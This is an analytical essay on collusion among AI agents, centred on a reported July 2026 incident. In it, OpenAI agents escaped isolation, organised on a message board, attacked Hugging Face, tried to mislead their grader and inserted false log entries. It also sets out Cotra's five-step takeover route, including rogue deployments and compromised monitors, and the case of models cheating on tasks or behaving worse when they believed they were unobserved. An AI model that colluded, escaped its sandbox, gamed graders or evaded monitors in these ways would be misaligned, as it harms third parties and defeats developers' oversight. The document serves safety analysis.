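The engineer Eric Drexler proposes a way to use AI that nobody fully trusts, based on diversity among the systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can get superhuman work out of AI without building a superhuman agent. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he describes an arrangement like a well-run organisation. Several systems propose plans, and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan with the help of AI advisers. Specialised agents then carry out small parts of it, each within a budget and a deadline, while other systems monitor the work and report to people.

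Drexler lists conditions that make it easier or harder for such systems to deceive people together:

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| If one system refuses | The plot can still work | The plot fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels |
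| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

He adds that developers have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right. For example, independent critics with different training catch more mistakes, so a company would want them even if it did not fear collusion. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) supports this. In groups of 2 to 16 agents that made the same total number of calls to a model, varied groups consistently did better than uniform ones, and adding more agents to a uniform group helped less and less.

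The large populations of 2026 look less reassuring when measured against Drexler's list. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem were copies of one model, and members of the same group could write to one another. Most of the other conditions on the left also held. Drexler shows how developers could make collusion difficult, but developers who want speed have a reason to run many copies of their best model and let them communicate.

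Critics object that the plan would fail against systems much more intelligent than people. If 20 such systems would all gain by cooperating, they would look for a way to do it, and they might find one that the designers had not thought of. They might predict one another's reasoning well enough to cooperate without communicating. Nobody can rule this out, but the objection doesn't show how systems would manage it if they answered single questions, had different information and could not tell who would check their answers. The objection is stronger against arrangements with just two systems, such as a debate in which each is supposed to expose the other's errors, because one successful agreement would defeat the arrangement.

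Another objection is that limited systems of this kind would be safe but might not achieve enough before somebody else built a dangerous one. Drexler proposes using them to plan defences and to test those defences with trial attacks. That could work as long as the developers who follow his advice stay ahead of those who do not.

### Whether misaligned systems would side with one another

Two AI systems with goals that people would reject probably disagree with each other too. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the hope that people could exploit this disagreement by making sure each system gains from betraying the other, but argues that the systems would ally anyway.

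AI systems with opposed goals can still have reason to form an alliance. Suppose two systems each want to control the world's resources. Each assigns a value of 1 to having control itself, and 0 to the other having control or to being switched off. If they overthrow humanity together and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, whereas if people switch them both off, each gets 0. They should therefore agree to the coin toss. The deal stops being attractive only if each system hates the other's victory as much as it values its own. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as being switched off.

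The calculation leaves out the people who own the computers. They could offer one of the systems continued operation and some of what it wants in return for exposing the other. A guaranteed 0.6 would be worth more to that system than a 50% chance of 1. Which alliance forms would then depend on whose promises are credible. AI systems might be able to examine each other's reasoning more closely than people can, which would help them trust each other. But the winner of the coin toss would have no need to keep its promises to the loser, and a system strong enough to win without a toss would have no reason to agree to one. People also have no established way to bind themselves to a bargain with an AI system.

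Disagreement between AI systems is a weak protection by itself, but people could strengthen it by making bargains that they are known to keep. Whether the systems would act together also depends heavily on how ambitious they are. A system that aims only for a high score on its current task would gain little from a conquest and could lose everything by joining one that failed.

### How groups of agents come to agree

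Agents can settle on a convention even when none of them has a goal that requires it. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) studied this with the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and one tells the other its name for an object. They receive no reward for agreeing. Groups of 24 GPT-4o agents with three possible names began with no clear preference and moved towards a single name, which differed from run to run.

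Tanaka explains this with a simple model. Each agent has a probability of using each name, and hearing a name shifts the probabilities:

new probabilities = (1 − α) × old probabilities + α × what the agent heard

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly one message affects the listener. If α is 0.2, an agent that is equally likely to say "cat" or "dog" and then hears "cat" becomes more likely to say "cat", with the probability rising from 0.5 to 0.6. Whichever word it says next influences another agent in the same way, so the group can come to agree on one word by chance.

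The winning option depends mostly on luck in a small group of agents and on slight shared preferences in a large one. When 8 agents chose between the names "cat" and "dog", the winner varied between runs, but with 800 agents "cat" consistently won. Random choices largely cancel out in a large population, while a weak preference that comes from the model is present in every copy and pushes the whole group the same way. A developer who tested 8 agents would therefore not have learned what 800 would do. The names were harmless, so this is evidence only about coordination, but a slight shared tendency towards something harmful might grow in the same way.

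A determined minority can also change a convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a population of 24 agents that had agreed on a name. Six agents then used a different name and never switched, and after 162 more interactions it had completely replaced the old one. This was a single run with one model, chosen because it reached agreement reliably. If the result holds more widely, controlling a quarter of a group could let an attacker redirect it or a developer correct it.

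Outside the laboratory, agreement among agents looks less consistent. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) follows agents that wrote on a wiki, a website that its users edit together. It covers 17 cases in which two forms competed, such as "deadline" and "horizon" for the same thing. Two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages. A model in which agents copy what they find on the page predicted a gap of 15 points. The researchers had no record of what the agents read, so the copying is an inference. The results suggest that agents can develop local habits without a plan or leader, and that these habits do not automatically spread through a whole population.

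### What larger teams can do

The largest of these experiments, Microsoft Research's *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), studied teamwork. Groups of agents had six hours to rebuild a complex program from scratch without internet access, and no agent was in charge. Each agent chose a piece of the work, announced its choice, shared what it learned, tested its code and added it to the common version. The score was the percentage of tests that the finished program passed.

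| Agents | Average for five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

On pandoc, increasing the number of agents from 1 to 128 added 17 points, but increasing it from 128 to 1,024 added only 4. A group of 128 agents also got the program to pass 30 per cent of the tests within half an hour, while a group of 8 needed an hour and a half. Since each extra agent brought extra computing, the results do not show that a large group would beat a single agent with the same total computing and more time.

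All the agents had the same instructions apart from an identification number, yet they took on different roles. In the group of 128, some began to choose reviewers with relevant experience, and two worked out a procedure for combining code that others then adopted. In the group of 1,024, agents took over work when another agent's attempt failed, so the group didn't depend on any one member. A hostile group with the same ability would be harder to stop by shutting down a few agents. But Zhan and colleagues had given these agents a common goal, a shared workspace and instructions to cooperate. Colluding agents would have to arrange all of that themselves and keep it hidden.

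Other experiments found smaller gains or none. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), increasing a group from 64 to 256 agents made no significant difference to the quality of its work, and about 45 per cent of the 256 chose to do nothing. The 64 agents already scored 0.964, so there was little left to improve. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5-mini's success rate on a benchmark of computer tasks, weighted by tests, was 51.4 per cent for a single agent, 54.3 per cent for a medium-sized group and 51.8 per cent for the largest. These differences are small, and the weaker GPT-5-nano showed no consistent trend.

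Agents can also become less productive as their group grows. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined groups in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. When the number of agents doubled from 10 to 20, efficiency per agent fell from 95.1 to 30.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini and from 44.6 to 18.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3. Planning became harder because each agent had more other agents to track and more possible actions to choose from. Total output still generally rose for the competent models.

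The limit exists partly because agents tend to make the same mistakes. By a standard statistical formula, *n* estimates whose errors have a correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* at 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to about 3.6 independent agents, and a thousand to just under 5. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a method for estimating from a small trial whether a team has such a ceiling or whether more agents would still add independent evidence. The ceiling applies when agents make judgements about the same question. It matters much less when a thousand agents can each search a different part of a network for weaknesses. Crawley and Tanaka cite work in which coordinated teams exploited software flaws better than a single agent did, and their theory of how a population of agents might grow depends on that advantage.

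AI agents that work well together can also behave worse. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares groups and single agents given a business goal, and its title gives the main finding. Nobody had designed the groups to get around the models' safety training. This is closer to harmful collusion than the experiments on names and software, because the groups behaved worse than individual agents did. But they were still pursuing a goal they had been given, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face, and neither case required a shared wish to overthrow anyone.

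## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, and whether they formed a society

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found their own way to communicate, organised joint projects and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By contrast, experimenters who study teamwork among AI agents usually give them a common goal, a way to communicate and an instruction to cooperate. The most detailed account of the OpenAI agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26.

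### How the attack developed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Each was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

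Many agents had tasks that they could not complete as instructed. Some software weaknesses cannot be exploited, and it is hard to know beforehand which ones. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible for this reason. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93 per cent were among these 198.

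The main message board began on the evening of July 8, when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 asked for help with one of the impossible tasks. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In that time, agents got past their isolation to reach the internet and tried in several ways to mislead the program that would grade them.

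On July 10 one agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them on the board. The next day agents broke into the company's systems, and hundreds more stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 took part. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, because they had not been discussing a common deadline, but it did not find out what. The attack had largely collapsed by the time Hugging Face, its victim, shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

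### Delegation and shared rules

About ten hours after the board started, a second agent with the same task introduced itself. It could use much more computing before its run ended, so PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. METR calls the second agent PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] wrote that it should build a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself, and then sent hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big].

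PHASEONE[big] was an important coordinator but not a commander. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and its share fell from roughly 20 per cent on July 9 to 5 per cent on July 11. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. Shutting down PHASEONE[big] alone would probably not have prevented the attack.

The agents also developed rules to avoid getting in one another's way. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. Each shared file had an owner, and only the owner could change it. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent looked up what the group had done in a similar situation and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it.

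The rules often worked badly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when none came. Others ignored holds or overwrote each other's work. On July 13, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. At least 19 agents did this, but only 429 messages carried a signature.

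METR concludes that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. But the agents looked for a general way to pass the test and never found one, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The whole effort also rested on a mistake. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had a way to work out the correct flag for any task, but they kept looking because they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and they had not corrected the mistake after 70,000 messages.

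### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the board's experiments were likely to end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, while giving the others useful information. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have gone ahead. A third agent, which still had a very large budget, questioned whether ending its run early was worthwhile but eventually agreed.

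These agents may have given up less than it seems. Many had already seen the flag for their task and expected the grader to fail them for it whatever they did next. The one with the large budget reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Even so, they used what they had left to help agents with other tasks. METR saw very few explicit trades of favours and no clear attempts to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

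OpenAI attributes this behaviour to training. It had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases during training they had also used improvised channels, which sometimes improved their scores. If this explanation is right, every copy already tended to help other agents, and a new batch would too, so the agents did not need to develop loyalty to one another over four days.

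### The few that held back

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. One said it was continuing because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

METR describes a few exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to use a hacked account to email the owner of a private dataset, but asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and it was not sent. The agent that vetoed it had apparently found the Hugging Face login details, so it was willing to help break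 into computers even though it objected to deceiving people.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts of what the agents did and wrote found that between three and six considered it. They wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way. Some posted warnings on the message board instead.

One would expect this silence if copies of a model tend to respond alike. But it is not a clean test of whether informers could break up such a group, because OpenAI had not given the agents an obvious way to report or any reward for doing so. A developer could find out fairly easily whether either would make a difference.

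### What the agents wanted, and how many took part

To study motives, the investigators had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared computers or login details | 66 |
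| See what they could find | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to learn about the grader for about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. On either account, the agents wanted to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack is therefore poor evidence that AI systems are hostile to people. But the third row of the table deserves attention, because computers and login details are useful for almost any goal.

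OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. If it launched 20,000, about 6 per cent used the message board and 3.5 per cent joined the attack; if it launched 50,000, 2.4 per cent used the board and 1.4 per cent joined. These percentages are low largely because most agents never found the board and so never had to choose whether to join. Of the agents that used it, about 58 per cent joined the attack. Agents with harder tasks and more computing power for reasoning were more likely to take part, so a smaller test with short runs might have revealed nothing unusual.

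### Events before and after the attack

Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, while OpenAI was still training the research model. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On June 27 an alert led staff to a group of agents using an improvised message board during the same hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the service they were using. OpenAI repaired it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders responsible for such incidents had not understood how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

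After the attack on Hugging Face, more agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. On July 19, some agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. An alert that day started an investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack and began to contain them. It then shut down the research model and models derived from it.

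OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from other agents that drew them off course. In a later experiment, agents were more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The result is preliminary and comes from the company that makes those products. Even with such a large reduction, a population of tens of thousands could contain a few agents that misbehave.

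Axios reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The software developer Simon Willison has reported that a group of agents made unwanted mass edits to a dormant wiki.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR gives June 26 as the official starting date but says nearly all its material was from July 7 or later. Either way, the period excluded the message boards in May and the break-in on July 19, so OpenAI's own report is the main account of both.

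OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

AI agents did most of the reading for the investigation, which is a more unusual problem. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators caught only later, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR warns that they may have made the attacking agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were, and says it cannot rule out that the agents doing the reading were deliberately deceptive.

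Some findings depend on this analysis more than others. The figure of 70,000 messages and files comes from OpenAI's stored data. The figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI system's classification of what each agent did, although Hugging Face's own records confirm that a break-in happened. Claims about motives are the least certain, because an AI system inferred them from what other AI systems wrote about themselves.

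### Civilisation, tribe or prompt loop

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described the events as the rise and fall of three "civilizations" at OpenAI. The first lasted from May until the crash on July 4, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third broke into OpenAI's own systems. He compared PHASEONE10841 to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great.

Some readers objected that Patel was treating programs as people. He replied that they could call them programs if they liked, but these programs had gained administrator access to a research cluster. He said that if he met an alien species that behaved this way, he would not hesitate to call it a civilisation. He also argued that the agents' behaviour is impossible to understand without words such as "intention" and "collaboration". Whatever people called the agents, he was concerned with whether more capable models could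 manipulate the training of their successors.

This is a good defence of words such as "plan" and "cooperate". Saying that an agent was waiting for permission helps to predict what it would do once it had permission. But "civilization" implies much more, such as a society that supports itself, has many purposes and lasts for generations. The group that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines, existed to pass a test and lasted about four days, until its members' runs ended.

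Patel's claim about continuity is better supported. The agents of July 19 used what earlier agents had left behind, and the research model had been in training while the earlier message boards existed, so the habit of using them could survive after OpenAI erased the messages. His word "secret" is less accurate, because OpenAI staff saw message boards in both May and June. The company's main failure was not recognising how important they were.

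Michael Morris, who studies how groups form shared norms, distinguishes swarms from tribes in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026). In a swarm, he writes, each member reacts to its neighbours, as ants and birds do, without leaders or a common script. Members of a tribe copy their peers, follow those with prestige, make sacrifices for the group and maintain its traditions. Morris argues that OpenAI's agents behaved like a tribe and that this makes them more powerful.

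Much of the record fits the description of a society. The agents had coordinators and rules, consulted precedent and took risks for one another. At least one copied another's idea for a personal mailbox on the board. But people come to trust their tribe over years, whereas these agents accepted assignments from strangers within minutes of finding the board. Their training explains this quick cooperation better than tribal bonds do. The group also behaved much like a swarm in Morris's sense when hundreds of agents switched to Hugging Face within hours. The evidence does not establish his claim that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community. They called themselves a collective, but they could have used the word without any such awareness.

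Cal Newport, a computer scientist, rejects this kind of language. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (Newport, 2026) describes an agent as only a program that prompts a language model in a loop. When the record of earlier steps becomes too long, the program can start a second loop to handle one part of the job, so Newport sees a swarm of agents as just a way to keep prompts short.

This description fits many multi-agent systems, but not this one. OpenAI had launched the 1,200 agents separately on their own tasks and tried to keep them apart, but they found one another. No central program had divided a job among them.

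Newport's other argument is stronger. Language models learn partly from science fiction, and studies show that their written reasoning does not always reflect how they reached an answer. When an agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the board, it may have been imitating how a character in a story would react. This is a good reason to doubt that the agents felt excitement and to treat the table of motives with caution. Their actions are less in doubt, because the messages changed what other agents did and Hugging Face's servers ran the agents' commands.

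Venkatesh Rao takes a third view in his newsletter, Contraptions, in an article he labels as AI-assisted. He thinks both sides let a familiar story fill gaps in the evidence. For example, when one agent leaves useful notes for another, this does resemble inheritance, but commentators go on to write about dynasties. The agents did something similar when they read about a strict grader and organised days of work around one that did not exist. Rao also argues that those who see only a failure of computer security overlook how much the agents organised for themselves.

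He separates three kinds of independence. The agents clearly made their own plans, and to some extent they created their own organisation, but nobody has shown that they adopted an ultimate goal of their own. This distinction fits the facts better than calling the agents a "civilization", a "tribe" or a "prompt loop", because it allows for agents that cooperate in sophisticated ways just to get a passing grade.

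Rao also suggests testing whether agents' words matter by changing what an agent writes, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether it acts differently. The July records contain something close to this test. One agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it did, though nothing else had changed.

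### Cotra's route from the attack to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing Karnofsky used in his argument about numbers, was one of the three investigators. Writing in a personal capacity, she said that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with incidents six months earlier, in which single agents cheated by, for example, editing the tests they had to pass. The July agents were far more numerous, cooperated more and had more ambitious plans. She later explained how a further jump of this size could lead to a takeover:

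1. Agents establish a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning that they keep running there without the company's knowledge.
2. They compromise the systems that are supposed to detect them.
3. They bring newer and more capable models into the group and try to make sure those models serve its interests.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the group controls the company and the development of future AI.
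5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, which lets the group seize power by force.

Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by early 2027. She did not predict a takeover by then.

The 50 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance. It is also not a probability. Each step depends on the one before, so all five together can be unlikely even if each is fairly likely. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent; at 50 per cent per step, it would be about 3 per cent.

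The July events give most support to the first step. Agents communicated for days without effective intervention and later gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's machines. But they were conspicuous, crashing a service and setting off alerts, and most of those attacking Hugging Face disappeared when their runs ended. An OpenAI researcher has said that the machines the agents took over on July 19 were separate from those with access to the models' weights. Agents that want only to pass a test also have little reason to keep running in secret afterward. Cotra answers that the July agents made little effort to hide from people and could easily have made more.

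As for the second step, the agents were already interested in falsifying records, though to deceive the grader. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, all of which looked like small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it saw affected the records its graders and monitors use. That is difficult to reconcile with METR's finding, because the false entries were in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. METR found no case of agents altering earlier entries. Deceiving a company for months would also mean defeating several independent monitors at once, which is much harder than inserting a false line that nobody is looking for.

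The third step requires new models to adopt the goals of old ones. On July 19 a different model used what its predecessors had left behind, but that does not show that it shared their goals. To pass on their goals, the agents would have to influence how the company trains the next model, and there is no evidence that they tried. In a milder version of this step, a developer can pass bad habits from one model to the next by accident. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common during one training run.

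Companies have strong commercial reasons to take the fourth step, and Anthropic says its models already lead about a quarter of its research and development. But companies can also slow down after a scare, as OpenAI did when it shut down the model responsible and, Axios reports, delayed the release of its next one, Astra. Cotra worries that there will be no equally clear warning again, because later groups of agents will hide their activity better or companies will cover up the problem. This is possible, but it assumes that agents get better at hiding faster than developers get better at finding them, and after July developers at least know what to look for.

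The fifth step is the furthest from anything that happened in July. The agents stole data and took over servers, but they controlled no weapons, factories or robots. Whether a later group could control them would depend largely on government decisions, such as whether to buy all their military AI from one developer and whether to let it operate weapons without human approval. One reader of Cotra's essay listed the ways AI might take power, including a coup by robots and the use of nuclear or biological weapons, and thought that most would not be available within six months. Cotra's timetable covers only the first step, so these methods would not need to be available by then. It leaves open how long the other four steps would take, and therefore how much time people would have to discover the group and shut it down.

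## AI systems compared to a hostile country

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world around 2027. All of them are far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and they think ten times as fast as anyone else. The reader is the national security adviser of a major state and must decide how worried to be. Amodei thinks a competent adviser would probably call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

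He lists five things the adviser should worry about:

- Autonomy: the country may be hostile and able to dominate the world through weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda or manufacturing.
- Misuse for destruction: if its people follow instructions, like mercenaries, terrorists could use some of them.
- Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a company may have built the country in order to rule everyone else.
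- Economic disruption: even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
- Indirect effects: rapid new technology could destabilise societies.

Only the danger Amodei calls autonomy requires the country itself to be hostile. An obedient country could still serve terrorists or a dictator, and a friendly one could still put millions of people out of work.

Amodei says the analogy is imperfect, because AI systems' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. He does not claim that any of the dangers is certain or even likely, and he accepts that AI may advance more slowly than he expects.

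### The hopeful version of 2024

Amodei first compared AI to a country in a hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person could do through a computer. The copies would work by themselves for days or weeks, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He discussed what they might do for health, poverty and peace, and thought, for example, that breakthroughs such as gene editing could come ten times as often.

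The 2024 essay also says the geniuses would be held back because experiments on cells and animals take time, some data do not exist, nobody can predict chaotic systems far ahead, and laws and habits change slowly. These limits would slow a hostile country too, since it would have to build factories and test weapons, but they do not appear in the adviser's five worries.

*Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, a forum post, presents the hopeful version of the comparison as alarming by reversing the roles. It imagines humans inside a data centre run by less intelligent beings, and asks whether the humans could take control of the outside world, perhaps by using robots.

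### What the comparison brings out

A security adviser assessing a new foreign power can count its soldiers and factories before learning what its leaders want. It makes sense to assess AI in the same order, because a developer can test whether a model is able to break into a server more easily than whether it ever would. But capability alone is a poor measure of danger, and states also judge one another by past conduct. AI systems more capable than people have no such record, which is a good reason to investigate their motives early, but not a reason to presume that they are hostile.

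In this comparison, numbers and speed also count as forms of power. At 100 times human speed, the top of the range in Amodei's definition, 50 million geniuses would do as much thinking as five billion at normal speed. Fifty million copies is plausible, given Li and Bye's estimate of what the chips could run.

States also prepare for wars they do not expect to fight. Amodei similarly argues that a credible risk justifies considerable sacrifice. He still wants governments to start with rules that make companies disclose what they find, partly because stricter rules would burden people who doubt the danger and may turn out to be right. The comparison supports some preparation but does not establish how much. States have also started wars over threats that never materialised.

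### Where AI systems differ from a country

A country can fight to keep outsiders off its territory, whereas AI instances run on machines that companies own and can switch off. Later in a conflict, however, the AIs' lack of territory could become a problem for people. The philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that data centres may be inside cities, so attacking them could kill many civilians. Distance weakens human armies but would offer little protection against software.

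A country also has a government that can decide on war, raise taxes and punish deserters. Amodei writes that the AI country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. But 50 million instances have no procedure for making that choice together. Goldstein suggests they might acquire one by beginning with strikes, pooling money to pay for shared projects, and eventually running a police force that punishes disobedient systems with cyberattacks.

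Goldstein adds that AI systems could fight without a government, in something like a civil war. A civil war is a better comparison than a foreign country in one respect, because AI systems and people would share networks and economies, much as two ethnic groups share a state. OpenAI's agents in July had rules and coordinators but no central command, and they still carried out a joint attack.

Citizens usually identify with their country, whereas copies of one AI model may represent both sides in a lawsuit. Goldstein proposes strengthening such divisions by giving each AI system a national identity as part of a human state. That would help only if loyalty to a state influenced the copies more than their shared training did.

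A more important difference is that countries can produce their own food and power, while AI instances depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models how long this dependence would protect people from an AI population that did not care about them. In the model, if AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. Trade can then leave both sides better off only if the AI population would lose more than a quarter of its output without human help.

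Greater capability does not change this condition, because it increases by the same proportion what the AI population could produce alone and what it gains from cooperation. But capable AI may also need less human help. People could make up for that by being able to damage the AI population, since threatening a tenth of its output counts for as much as having a tenth of its output depend on them. The threat would weaken over time if AI production grew and the potential damage did not. Mohseni accepts that AI systems with no use for the resources people need might leave people alone.

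Finally, a developer can pause AI instances, retrain them or start millions more, whereas a state at war could not retrain the enemy population. Amodei's remedies for hostile AI rely on this control. He wants companies to train good character into models, examine their internal workings, monitor their behaviour and publish the problems they find, and he wants laws that require this disclosure. The comparison with a hostile country conveys how serious the danger might be, but it is a poor guide to what to do about it, at least while people still control the machines.

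### What "hostile" means, and how many minds there are

Countries become hostile over borders, trade, religion or past wars, and diplomats can often find out what an enemy wants and offer some of it. An AI model's motives come from its training. Amodei rejects both the view that a model trained to obey could never turn on people and the view that training inevitably produces a desire for power. He thinks models absorb many human traits from their training text, and that something may go wrong when developers shape these traits into a character. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals.

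Destructive behaviour in an AI can have strange causes, as one of Amodei's examples shows. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks, but some of the tasks made cheating possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it was a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company understand the tasks. The new instruction stopped behaviour that would have looked like hostility in a foreign power.

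An adviser who calls an AI population hostile might mean that it wants to harm people, that people are in the way of something else it wants, or that it is obeying a hostile owner. Deterrence might work on the owner, but it would not work on agents with nothing to lose. Many of OpenAI's agents in July took further risks when they already expected to fail their tasks.

Hostility would be distributed differently among 50 million copies of one mind than among 50 million different people. Suppose any given mind has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Among 50 million people whose characters vary independently, about 50,000 would be dangerous, and the others could restrain them. With 50 million perfect copies, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none is dangerous and a 0.1 per cent chance that all are. The average number of dangerous minds is the same in both cases, but a police force that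 could deal with 50,000 criminals could not deal with 50 million.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because a flaw may appear only in certain situations. Amodei uses a version of this argument against the hope that AI systems will keep one another in check. Companies share training methods, which may fail in the same way everywhere, and because training is expensive, all systems may derive from a very small number of base models. Fifty million instances might therefore provide only a few independent chances that some will be loyal and keep the others in check.

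Copying has one advantage for the adviser, since testing one copy can reveal something about all of them. But the results can mislead if the model knows it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse.

### Why countries fight

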